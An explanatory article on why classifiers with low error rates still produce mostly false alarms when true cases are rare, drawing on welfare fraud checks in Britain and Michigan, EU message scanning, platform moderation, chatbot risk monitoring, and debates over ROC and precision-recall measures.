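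The full programme began in August 2025 without the PAYE check at the start. The experienced staff weren't available, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Nobody assessed how dropping the check would affect families. The travel search also went back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the programme had begun.

By the end of October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families. The National Audit Office compares the outcomes, as of April 2026, with those of the pilot. Both columns include the people cleared by PAYE checks, so that the comparison is fair.

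| | Pilot | 2025 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC had therefore stopped payments to 14,156 families that it later found eligible or cleared through PAYE, 59% of the total.

The larger pool explains why so many families were affected, but probably not the higher share of mistakes. The pilot used a random sample, so true cases should have been about as common among all claimants as in the pilot. About 1.1% of the sample turned out to be ineligible, and the travel match wrongly flagged about 1% of everyone else. The travel match was far more precise than the imaginary agency's classifier, which had the same false-positive rate, because true cases were about a hundred times as common among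 the people it checked. Even the pilot's more careful process would have stopped payments to about 49,000 eligible families if it had been applied to all 6.9 million.

The share of stopped payments that were justified fell from 61% to 38%. Without its PAYE check, the pilot's figure would have been 54%, so the missing check accounts for about seven of the 23 percentage points. For the rest, HMRC points to its decision in October 2025 to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. The five-year search may also have contributed, since it could pick up old absences, including some from before the child was born. PAYE checks cleared a larger share of families than in the pilot, which suggests that the matches had got worse, though the later version of the check was also more lenient.

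The travel records had their own faults. They showed intended journeys, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. They covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. People from Northern Ireland often flew home through Dublin and crossed the land border, which left no record of their return. These faults also existed during the pilot, when the PAYE check caught some of the resulting errors before they cost anyone money.

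The 38% may be slightly too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible. For trips to most European countries, claimants had to deal with a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

HMRC estimates that the 2025 programme saved £60 million. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of only £3,200 in compensation, though that doesn't measure the stress of losing the money for weeks. When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it put the PAYE check back at the beginning, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and gave families a month to reply before stopping any payment. The restored check won't help people who are self-employed or live on benefits, and they make up most of the cases, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

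### Michigan's MiDAS

HMRC's staff decided whether to suspend each payment, but Michigan's unemployment agency let its software accuse people of fraud and start collecting money from them. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared benefit claims with employers' records, sent questionnaires to people whose records didn't match, and issued findings of fraud, often without any staff involved.

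The state later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017).

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the state reversed about 70% of the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier partial review.

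Most of the people the state cleared had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS was therefore much more precise at detecting overpayments than these figures show, but it was hopeless at detecting fraud because it had no way of judging intent.

MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes a set of fixed "logic trees" and calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The rules classed people as having committed fraud if they failed to answer the questionnaire within 10 days, or 14 by post. They did the same to anyone who ticked certain answers, even if the person also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.

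Some of the mismatches were also artificial. According to the complaint summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), MiDAS averaged a person's income over each quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost their job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. Averaging would assign them $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so they would appear to have hidden earnings in all eight weeks on benefits.

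Bad rules explain most of this failure, since they would have produced the same kinds of error in a town of 500 people. Bad data may also have contributed. Government Technology reports that state officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with importing records from a 30-year-old mainframe. Measuring the effect of pool size separately would require knowing how many claims MiDAS checked and what share of them were actually fraudulent.

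Widening the search made it more dangerous to turn a mismatch into a fraud finding when a claimant missed the deadline for answering a questionnaire. The complaint says MiDAS went back through six years of claims and posted questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. Former claimants had little reason to log in, so they were especially likely to miss the deadline.

After Patti Jo Cahoo didn't answer a questionnaire posted to her online account, Michigan sought $7,095 in benefits back and added a $28,380 penalty. The state could also seize tax refunds and take money from wages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state was refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, and that a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024. Cahoo's own lawsuit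 against two of the agency's supervisors failed. The appeals court found that she and the other remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and that the supervisors had broken no clearly established law (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

### Checking bank accounts for signs of ineligibility

A British law passed in 2025 extends welfare checks to bank records. Under the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can order banks to search for accounts that receive universal credit, pension credit or employment and support allowance, and to report those that show signs of ineligibility. The search also covers linked accounts. Most of the work will be done by 15 large banks, which receive 97% of these payments, according to a minister's letter (Sherlock).

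The flags come from fixed rules. DWP won't publish the full list, but Which? gives the two examples DWP has shared: having savings above £16,000 while claiming universal credit, and apparently spending more than four weeks abroad while claiming pension credit. DWP has said it will not use AI to examine the account data, according to Money Wellness.

The law has several safeguards. Under DWP's code of practice, DWP may demand information only when this is necessary and proportionate, and banks may send only what it asks for. Parliament named the three benefits in the Act, a change welcomed by the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection (ICO). The Act also requires codes of practice before DWP uses the power, and an independent review of how it is working.

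The minister responsible told Parliament that the bank checks would save about £950 million over the forecast period, out of £1.5 billion in savings from all the welfare measures in the bill (Hansard). In January 2026, DWP promised to update its assessment of costs and benefits within 12 months of the Act becoming law (Western (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*).

Critics start with the number of people checked. Big Issue's *UK faces another Post Office Horizon scandal* warns that an error rate of just 1% could mean 100,000 wrongful flags. Its title refers to the faulty accounting software that led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent British postmasters. A speaker in the House of Lords put the figure for universal credit at 75,000 (Westminster Brief). That is about 1% of the 7.7 million people on universal credit reported in *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025),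 a briefing from the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG).

The multiplication is correct, but the 1% is an assumption, and the result doesn't show what share of flags would be wrong. The table adds the correct flags for three possible prevalence rates, assuming the checks find 90% of true cases.

| Claimants who break the savings rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 346,500 | 73,150 | 83% |
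| 2% | 138,600 | 75,460 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 34,650 | 76,615 | 31% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, so if the 1% were correct, the critics' figure would be about right in every row. But if a system produces 75,000 wrong flags, its precision could still be fairly high or poor.

Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that banks will have to monitor every account in the country to find the ones that receive benefits. This is a serious privacy concern, but monitoring every account has little effect on precision. A bank can tell reliably whether an account receives universal credit, so the tens of millions of accounts that don't will produce almost no extra flags. Linked accounts are the exception, because they can bring in people who claim nothing themselves.

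Wrong flags are more likely to come from exceptions that a simple rule leaves out. A bank can read a balance of £17,000 correctly and still flag an innocent person. Big Issue gives the example of disabled people whose accounts hold money for their care. It also mentions carers who go abroad to look after a dying parent. The pension credit rule relies on the same kind of inference about travel that went wrong with child benefit.

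The harm will depend largely on whether DWP contacts people before it stops their money. CPAG says benefit suspensions during investigations already put families at risk of destitution. If DWP contacts people first, as HMRC now does, most of the 75,000 people in the critics' example would have to answer a letter. If it suspends payments first, they could go weeks without money for rent and food.

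## What happens when every message or post is scanned?

Online platforms check far more items than banks do, and true cases are rarer. In 2024 Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide for child sexual abuse material and identified just over 26,000, or about one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). By comparison, about one European card payment in 6,700 is fraudulent. Whether most flags from such a wide search are correct depends on what the software looks for.

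### Known images, new images and conversations

The easiest task is finding copies of images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. Software turns each image into a hash, or digital fingerprint, and compares it with a database of known hashes. The most widely used tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The European Commission cites an estimate, based on testing, that PhotoDNA wrongly flags no more than 1 in 50 billion images.

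It isn't clear whether that means 1 in 50 billion images or 1 in 50 billion comparisons. As with face searches, the difference matters. If the rate applies to each comparison and the database holds five million hashes, about one innocent image in 10,000 would match at least one of them.

New images are harder to identify because a classifier has to judge them from patterns it has learned. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, says its classifier can reach 99% precision, which the European Commission equates with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Those figures can both be correct only if roughly one image in ten is a true case. If true cases were as rare as in Microsoft's scans, a classifier with that false-positive rate and 90% recall would have a precision of about 0.2%.

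Conversations are even harder to classify. Much online grooming, in which an adult befriends a child in order to abuse them, looks like ordinary chat. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reports that moderators confirmed 87% of the conversations its software flagged as grooming in 2024. But grooming is probably much more common there than in most people's email. If it were a hundred times rarer and the software's error rates stayed the same, there would be 1,300 false flags for every 87 correct ones, instead of 13, and precision would fall to 6%. Threats of violence are also hard to identify, since a joke or a song lyric can use the same words as a real threat.

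### Ten billion messages a day

Suppose a messaging service carries 10 billion messages a day, about a tenth of what WhatsApp reported in 2020. Suppose also that one message in a million is a true case, and that the classifier catches 90% of true cases.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in a million | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
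| 1 in 50 billion | 9,000 | 0.2 | over 99.99% |

If a reviewer can check one flag a minute for eight hours, the service would need about 21,000 reviewers a day at the highest rate and 40 at the middle one. Someone who sends 50 messages a day would be wrongly flagged about every three weeks at the highest rate and about once in 55 years at the middle one. In practice, wrong flags would fall more often on some people, such as parents who send each other pictures of their children.

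### What European law allows

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that critics call "Chat Control". The original draft covered even end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Both the European Parliament and the member states rejected that part, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

As of early December 2026, EU law allows companies to scan private messages for abuse material but doesn't require it. This permission is a temporary exemption from privacy rules that lawmakers adopted in July, after an earlier one lapsed on 3 April 2026, and it runs until April 2028. The new law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm any new image or suspected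 grooming before the company reports it, but the law doesn't require this for known images. Companies must also publish their error rates, with the first reports due six months after the law took effect.

Negotiators are still arguing over permanent rules. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Parliament would allow searches only for known images, only among specific users, and only with a judge's approval. Those limits would improve precision because prevalence would be higher among those users and matching known images is the most accurate method. But they would also miss newly made images and abusers whom nobody suspects yet, the cases most likely to involve a child in current danger.

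The rules on encrypted messages may not be settled either. The German Bar Association warns that a proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks, would drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. Companies could then scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, it was far from certain on 2 December that the talks would finish on 8 December as planned.

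The gap between the two exemptions gave a rough test of how much they matter. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concern about the lapse. Yet Germany's federal police, the BKA, still received over 10,000 reports a month, and *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) concludes that the lapse had changed nothing. This is weak evidence, because the BKA received about 17,000 reports a month on average in 2024, so "over 10,000" could still be a large drop. Also, only 36% of the 2024 reports concerning the EU came from chat, messaging or email services, with the rest coming from social media and other services.

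### What the published error rates measure

Five companies reported on their scanning under the old exemption, and they calculated their error rates in different ways.

| Company | Error rate, 2024 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items that Meta restored, as a share of those it acted on |
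| Yubo | 13% | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | None | Too little data, according to the company |

Google's and Yubo's figures are the share of flags that were wrong, which is one minus precision. They don't show how many innocent messages the software checked. None of the figures above is a false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent messages that get flagged.

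If the claimed error rate of 1 in 50 billion applied to each image, Google's ten errors would imply that it scanned about 500 billion images in a year. More likely, the claimed rate leaves out some errors, where the match was technically correct but the original image should never have been in the database. Several companies check the quality of their hashes for this reason.

Meta's figure is almost certainly too low, because it counts only mistakes that someone got Meta to reverse. Users appealed about 5% of the actions, and 2.3% of those appeals succeeded. If Meta was wrong equally often about the actions nobody appealed, it made about 35,000 mistakes, not just the 1,800 it reversed. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the real number is probably between the two, assuming Meta judged the appeals correctly.

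The European Commission concludes that there is too little data to say definitively whether the scanning is proportionate, but that nothing indicates it is disproportionate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, objects to making the exemption permanent on that basis (Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*). His objection is fair as far as the evidence goes, because the companies publish incompatible figures that neither they nor their critics can use to show whether scanning is accurate.

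### Why "not criminal" doesn't mean "wrongly flagged"

Critics often cite a much worse figure from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which found that about 48% of the 205,728 reports it received in 2024 did not involve a crime under German law. Nearly all the reports came from companies by way of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. Switzerland's federal police have put their share of non-criminal reports at around 80%.

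These figures are consistent with Google's 0.54% because a company checks whether an image breaks its rules or American law, while the police check whether someone committed a crime under their own country's law. A picture that two 16-year-olds exchanged by consent can be what the software was looking for and still be legal in Germany. Sweden told the European Commission that some reports it receives don't describe a crime under Swedish law, and that several reports may concern one user and become a single case. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases.

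According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed abuse material in about 20% of them and recorded 11% as false positives. Counting every unconfirmed report as a false positive would have overstated the share of false positives about sevenfold.

Companies and police sometimes mistake legal material for child abuse material. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and Google closed his account and reported him. The New York Times later reported that the police had cleared him but Google would not restore the account. Germany's federal police, the BKA, accused a web-hosting company of distributing child abuse material when the files were two legal YouTube videos, and admitted the error only after a journalist asked (Meister (2026),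 in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*).

It makes little difference to the 16-year-olds whether the software or the law was responsible, because strangers have looked at their private pictures either way. The 48% is therefore a reasonable measure of the burden on users and police, though a poor one of the software's accuracy.

### The scientists and the child-protection groups

More than 500 researchers signed an open letter in September 2025 against an earlier version of the law. They warned that the best detectors would have "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates" if used on hundreds of millions of people, according to TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*. Nearly 600 signed another letter before the December 2026 talks (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

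In *Decision Theory in Practice*, Wilde puts Chat Control in the same class as polygraph tests for spies and cancer screening of people without symptoms, and illustrates the comparison by scaling up the National Research Council's polygraph table. The comparison works for grooming, where the signal is weak and the truth is hard to establish, but not for known images, because hash matching wrongly flags far fewer innocent people than a polygraph does.

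An earlier letter, from 2023, did criticise hash matching. Its signatories pointed out that someone could create a harmless picture with the same hash as an illegal one, then use it to frame people or flood the police with false reports. In its *EU academic letter response*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection likens this to flooding fire departments with false alarms, and says it has used such tools for more than ten years to get millions of images and videos removed. That record is good evidence of how the tools perform in ordinary use, but weaker evidence of how they withstand deliberate attacks, which a test on ordinary pictures wouldn't reveal.

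Child-protection groups also defend scanning by pointing to what it finds. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for scanning, including scanning for grooming. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024, although the increase could come from more scanning as well as more grooming.

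Evidence on how many children the reports help is incomplete. Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children through NCMEC's reports, about one child for every 3,000 reports. Many other countries can't separate children found through reports from those found in other ways. The European Commission argues that no numerical standard for children rescued would be appropriate, because abuse does such harm to children. In the cost model, a find is valued so highly that a great many wrong flags might be acceptable, provided that each does little harm. Removing known images also spares victims their further circulation, even when it leads to no rescue.

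### Wrongful bans and reversed decisions

In the summer of 2025, Instagram and Facebook users around the world complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, in many cases for child sexual exploitation. More than 100 contacted the BBC, and Meta restored some accounts after the BBC asked about them. Meta admitted a technical error that affected Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

The complaints don't show what share of bans was wrong. Meta's services have more than three billion users, so wrongly banning one in 100,000 would affect over 30,000 people, even if nearly all bans were justified. Meta had said in January 2025 that 10–20% of its daily content removals might be mistakes, but that estimate covered all its rules, not just those on child abuse.

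The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it doesn't set a formula for them. The Act also gives users a right to complain, and platforms may not decide complaints by software alone. By the Commission's count, users have challenged about 165 million decisions this way, and platforms have reversed about 30% of them.

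That is far above the 2.3% for Meta's child-abuse cases, but reversal rates are hard to compare because they depend on how well a platform corrects its mistakes as well as how many it makes. A low rate can mean that moderation is accurate or that the appeals process upholds decisions without properly reviewing them. Having independent reviewers check a random sample of removals would avoid this problem because the sample wouldn't depend on who complained.

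### Prevalence as a published figure

Platforms also publish prevalence, which Meta defines as the share of views that went to content breaking its rules. YouTube calls its version the "violative view rate". Both companies estimate the figure by having people review a sample of views. Pinterest does the same with help from language models.

Published prevalence counts views, so a post that a million people saw weighs a million times as much as one that a single person saw. It also leaves out posts that the platform removed before anyone saw them, even though the classifier had to check those too. A published prevalence of 0.05% therefore can't be put directly into the precision formula to calculate a platform's precision.

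Prevalence is a good measure of what moderation misses, but it doesn't count innocent posts removed by mistake. A platform that deleted everything would have a prevalence of zero. Platforms need to report both prevalence and mistakes, as Meta did after it relaxed its moderation in January 2025. It had stopped searching automatically for many less serious violations and required more confidence before removing posts. In the following quarter, Meta reported about half as many mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%.

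### A different threshold for each sanction

A platform has options between doing nothing and calling the police. Under the cost rule, the more a sanction would hurt an innocent user, the more certain the platform should be before applying it. The table illustrates this with invented costs, comparing each sanction with the next milder one.

| Sanction | One mistake is as bad as | Apply above a probability of |
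|---|---|---|
| Show the post to fewer people | 1/9 of a missed case | 10% |
| Remove the post | 1 missed case | 50% |
| Ban the account | 9 missed cases | 90% |
| Report the person to the police | 99 missed cases | 99% |

If one post in a million is a true case, a score must be about 111,000 times as common among true cases as among non-cases to justify demoting a post, and about 99 million times as common to justify reporting it. Few classifiers can provide evidence strong enough for a report, so a person usually needs to look at the post first. The EU's rule on new images and grooming likewise requires human review before a report.

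The right threshold also depends on how serious the offence is. Missing a murder plot is much worse than missing an insult, so the threshold for reporting a suspected murder plot should be lower than the table suggests. Demotion is mild, but it can still do harm. Users may never notice it and so don't appeal, which means a platform can make many mistakes without hearing about them. The Digital Services Act therefore requires platforms to give users reasons for demoting a post as well as for removing it.

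### Conversations with chatbots

AI companies now scan users' conversations with chatbots for signs of danger. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the estimate considerably.

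OpenAI matches its response to the risk. ChatGPT can respond to signs of distress by suggesting a helpline, which does little harm if the user was only writing a story. OpenAI may also alert the parents of a teenager who has a linked account, and it accepts that some of these alerts will be false alarms. In August 2025, it described a stricter process for threats to other people. Software sends the conversation to human reviewers, who may contact the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said then that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

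Suppose one in 10 million of those 800 million users is planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one user in 100,000 would flag 72 attackers and 8,000 other people, a precision of under 1%. Reviewers could read all 8,072 conversations, but they can't judge what someone intends from a conversation as reliably as they can tell what a picture shows.

The best-known missed case is from Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent conversations. Staff had discussed telling the police, the Wall Street Journal reported, but the company decided the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk. OpenAI later loosened its criteria and said it would refer the same account to the police under the new ones.

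A looser standard will also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Schools offer some evidence of how this can happen. Many American districts scan pupils' messages and documents with software from a company called Gaggle. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, had judged almost two thirds of about 1,200 incidents flagged over ten months to be non-issues. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over a joke in an online chat that the software had flagged. Gaggle and OpenAI differ in what they scan and who reviews the flags, so the Kansas figure can't be used to estimate OpenAI's precision.

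Public pressure on these thresholds comes more from missed threats than from mistaken reports. A company's failure to report a user who later kills someone usually becomes widely known, but a novelist frightened by a police visit may tell nobody. A company that wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to report too many users, just as banks have reason to report too many transactions when they face fines for missing money laundering. To judge whether a company reports too much, outsiders would need to know how many users it refers to the police and what the police find.

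## Why do the usual tests of a classifier fail to warn of this?

Many classifiers that raise mostly false alarms in use had excellent test results. Developers need labelled true cases to test on, but a random sample from a pool where one item in 10,000 is a true case would contain hardly any. They therefore gather true cases wherever they can find them and add a similar number of non-cases. This balanced set can give good estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, but its precision figure applies only to pools where about half the items are true cases.

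The table compares the agency's classifier on a balanced test set and in its real pool.

| | Half are true cases | 1 in 10,000 is a true case |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Precision falls sharply even though both error rates stay the same. Accuracy goes up, because this classifier is better at recognizing non-cases than true cases, and the second pool is almost all non-cases. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls with precision.

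A test set can mislead even if it is far from balanced. In a competition to find early cancer in images of the gullet, about 5% of the training images showed cancer. Jaspers and colleagues report that one team's classifier was 97% accurate on images the team had held back, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 95%. The classifier's precision was 78% at a threshold that missed a third of the cancers, and fell to 9% at a threshold low enough to catch 90% of them.

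### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Accuracy, precision and F1 each describe a classifier's performance at a single threshold. Researchers who compare classifiers before choosing a threshold usually report the area under a curve.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The polygraph's 90% and the 98% for the bell-curve classifier that had a precision of 0.7% at one threshold were both areas under ROC curves.

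The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing gives an area equal to the prevalence.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calculates both areas for one classifier on two groups of patients.

| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.934 | 0.934 |
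| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.918 | 0.463 |
| Precision-recall area from guessing | 0.500 | 0.050 |

The ROC area is the same in both groups because recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row of the four-outcome table. The precision-recall area halves, from 0.918 to 0.463. But 0.463 is nine times what guessing would achieve at that group's prevalence, while 0.918 is less than twice what guessing would achieve in the other group. A precision-recall area therefore means little without the prevalence.

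### Which area suits rare cases?

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots mislead people when true cases are rare. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 true cases, first with 1,000 non-cases and then with 10,000. At one threshold it caught 500 true cases in both runs, but raised 160 false alarms in the first and 1,600 in the second. Precision fell from about 75% to 25%, while the point on the ROC curve did not move.

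They also simulated two classifiers that both have a ROC area of 0.8 but differ in how they rank the highest-scoring items. At a threshold that catches 20% of true cases, one wrongly flags 0.16% of non-cases and the other 5.4%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, their precision would be 11% and 0.4%, a difference that ROC area alone does not show.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated three classifiers at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 1%. Each classifier's ROC area stayed constant, so low prevalence doesn't inflate it. The precision-recall areas changed drastically, and neither subtracting the score for random guessing nor dividing by it made them comparable across datasets.

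To assess performance on the highest-scoring items, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial ROC area that covers only low false-positive rates. Their example stops at 10%, which is still far too high for a very sparse pool. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a classifier with a 10% false-positive rate can't have a precision above 0.1%. Reaching 50% precision would take a false-positive rate of at most about 1 in 10,000, a thousandth of the example's limit. An analyst could set the limit lower, but would then need enough non-cases to measure such a small rate.

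McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how the two areas differ mathematically. In the terms used here:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-positive rate ÷ flag rate)

Both averages use each true case's score in turn as the threshold. The flag rate is the share of all items that score above that threshold. Dividing by the flag rate gives more weight to false positives at strict thresholds, where the classifier flags few items.

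Suppose a classifier ranks 100 items, and the only two true cases are in 2nd and 50th place. The table shows what happens if a better classifier moves one of them up by a single place.

| | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.750 | 0.270 |
| 2nd place moves to 1st | 0.755 | 0.520 |
| 50th place moves to 49th | 0.755 | 0.2704 |

The ROC area rises equally with both improvements, while the precision-recall area nearly doubles with the first and barely changes with the second. A team that can investigate only one item a day should care mostly about the first, but a doctor who wants to miss as few cancers as possible may care more about the second. McDermott and colleagues therefore say the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the classifier, not on how rare the cases are. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are costly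 and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as in picking molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They prefer the ROC area when missed cases are harmful or when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used.

Their warning about fairness is also relevant to widened pools. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose whichever random change to the scores most improved either the ROC area or the precision-recall area. Choosing by ROC area improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group but made it worse in the 1% group. On real datasets, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalences and clearer where the prevalences differed more.

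A widened pool is a mixture of this kind, because true cases are common in the referred group and very rare in the added group. An agency that picks its classifier by the precision-recall area for the whole pool may therefore choose one that is good at sorting the people the agency was already checking.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the precision-recall area better for rare cases. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Some papers published in 2026 still criticise the ROC area. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says the ROC area can be deceptive when true cases are rare and calls the precision-recall curve "often more informative". *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for any task where the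 share of wrong flags must be controlled.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the task of comparing results across datasets with that of communicating them. The ROC area is better for comparison. But Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that readers who see a high ROC area tend to expect reliable flags, and McDermott and colleagues accept that this can be a weakness when communicating results.

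Comparing the two areas can also show when something besides prevalence has hurt a classifier's performance. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested a gene-finding program called MiRFinder on two datasets. Its precision-recall area fell from 0.945 on the first to 0.106 on the second, where true cases were much rarer. Its ROC area also fell, from 0.992 to 0.772, which the change in prevalence can't explain. The non-cases in the first dataset were scrambled copies of real genes, while those in the second were natural stretches of a worm's DNA, which were probably harder to distinguish from real genes.

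### What neither area shows

An operator runs a classifier at one threshold, but the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves average over many thresholds that nobody would use. Neither area gives the recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold or accounts for the prevalence in the pool where the classifier will run. The precision-recall area reflects only the prevalence in the test set.

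In the gullet competition, a classifier's ROC area could give little indication of its precision. In the development phase, which scored classifiers at about 1% prevalence, one team had a ROC area of 0.78, but its precision at 90% recall was about 1%, no better than flagging every image. Another team had a ROC area of 0.83 and a precision of 1.5%. On the full collection, where roughly one image in ten showed cancer, the second team's ROC area was 0.82 and its precision was 16%.

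### Two benchmarks recalculated for rare cases

*HALLMARK*, the benchmark for programs that look for fabricated references, reports the recall and false-positive rate of each checker, so anyone can calculate precision at another prevalence. In its main test set, 54% of the references are fabricated. The table shows four of the language models it tested, all since superseded.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on the test set | Precision on the test set | Precision at 2% prevalence |
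|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.63 | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 0.89 | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 0.77 | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 0.73 | 61% | 3% |

An editor who chose by F1 score would prefer DeepSeek-V3.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at 2% prevalence, DeepSeek would raise about 38 false alarms for each fabricated reference it caught, while Gemini would raise about five. Gemini still isn't better for every purpose, because it would miss half the fabricated references.

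The checkers rank in the same order of precision at any prevalence, because precision depends only on prevalence and the likelihood ratio, and prevalence is the same for all of them. A benchmark can therefore identify the most precise checker even when nobody knows how common fabricated references are, but it can't show whether that checker is good enough to use.

*Fusion Under Component Failure*, the study of AI-image detectors, used 1,000 real faces and 1,000 generated ones. The best single detector and the ensemble had the same accuracy.

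| | Best single detector | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Recall | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| F1 score | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Real faces wrongly flagged | 7 of 1,000 | 66 of 1,000 |
| Precision at 50% prevalence | 99% | 94% |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 57% | 13% |
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 11% | 1.4% |

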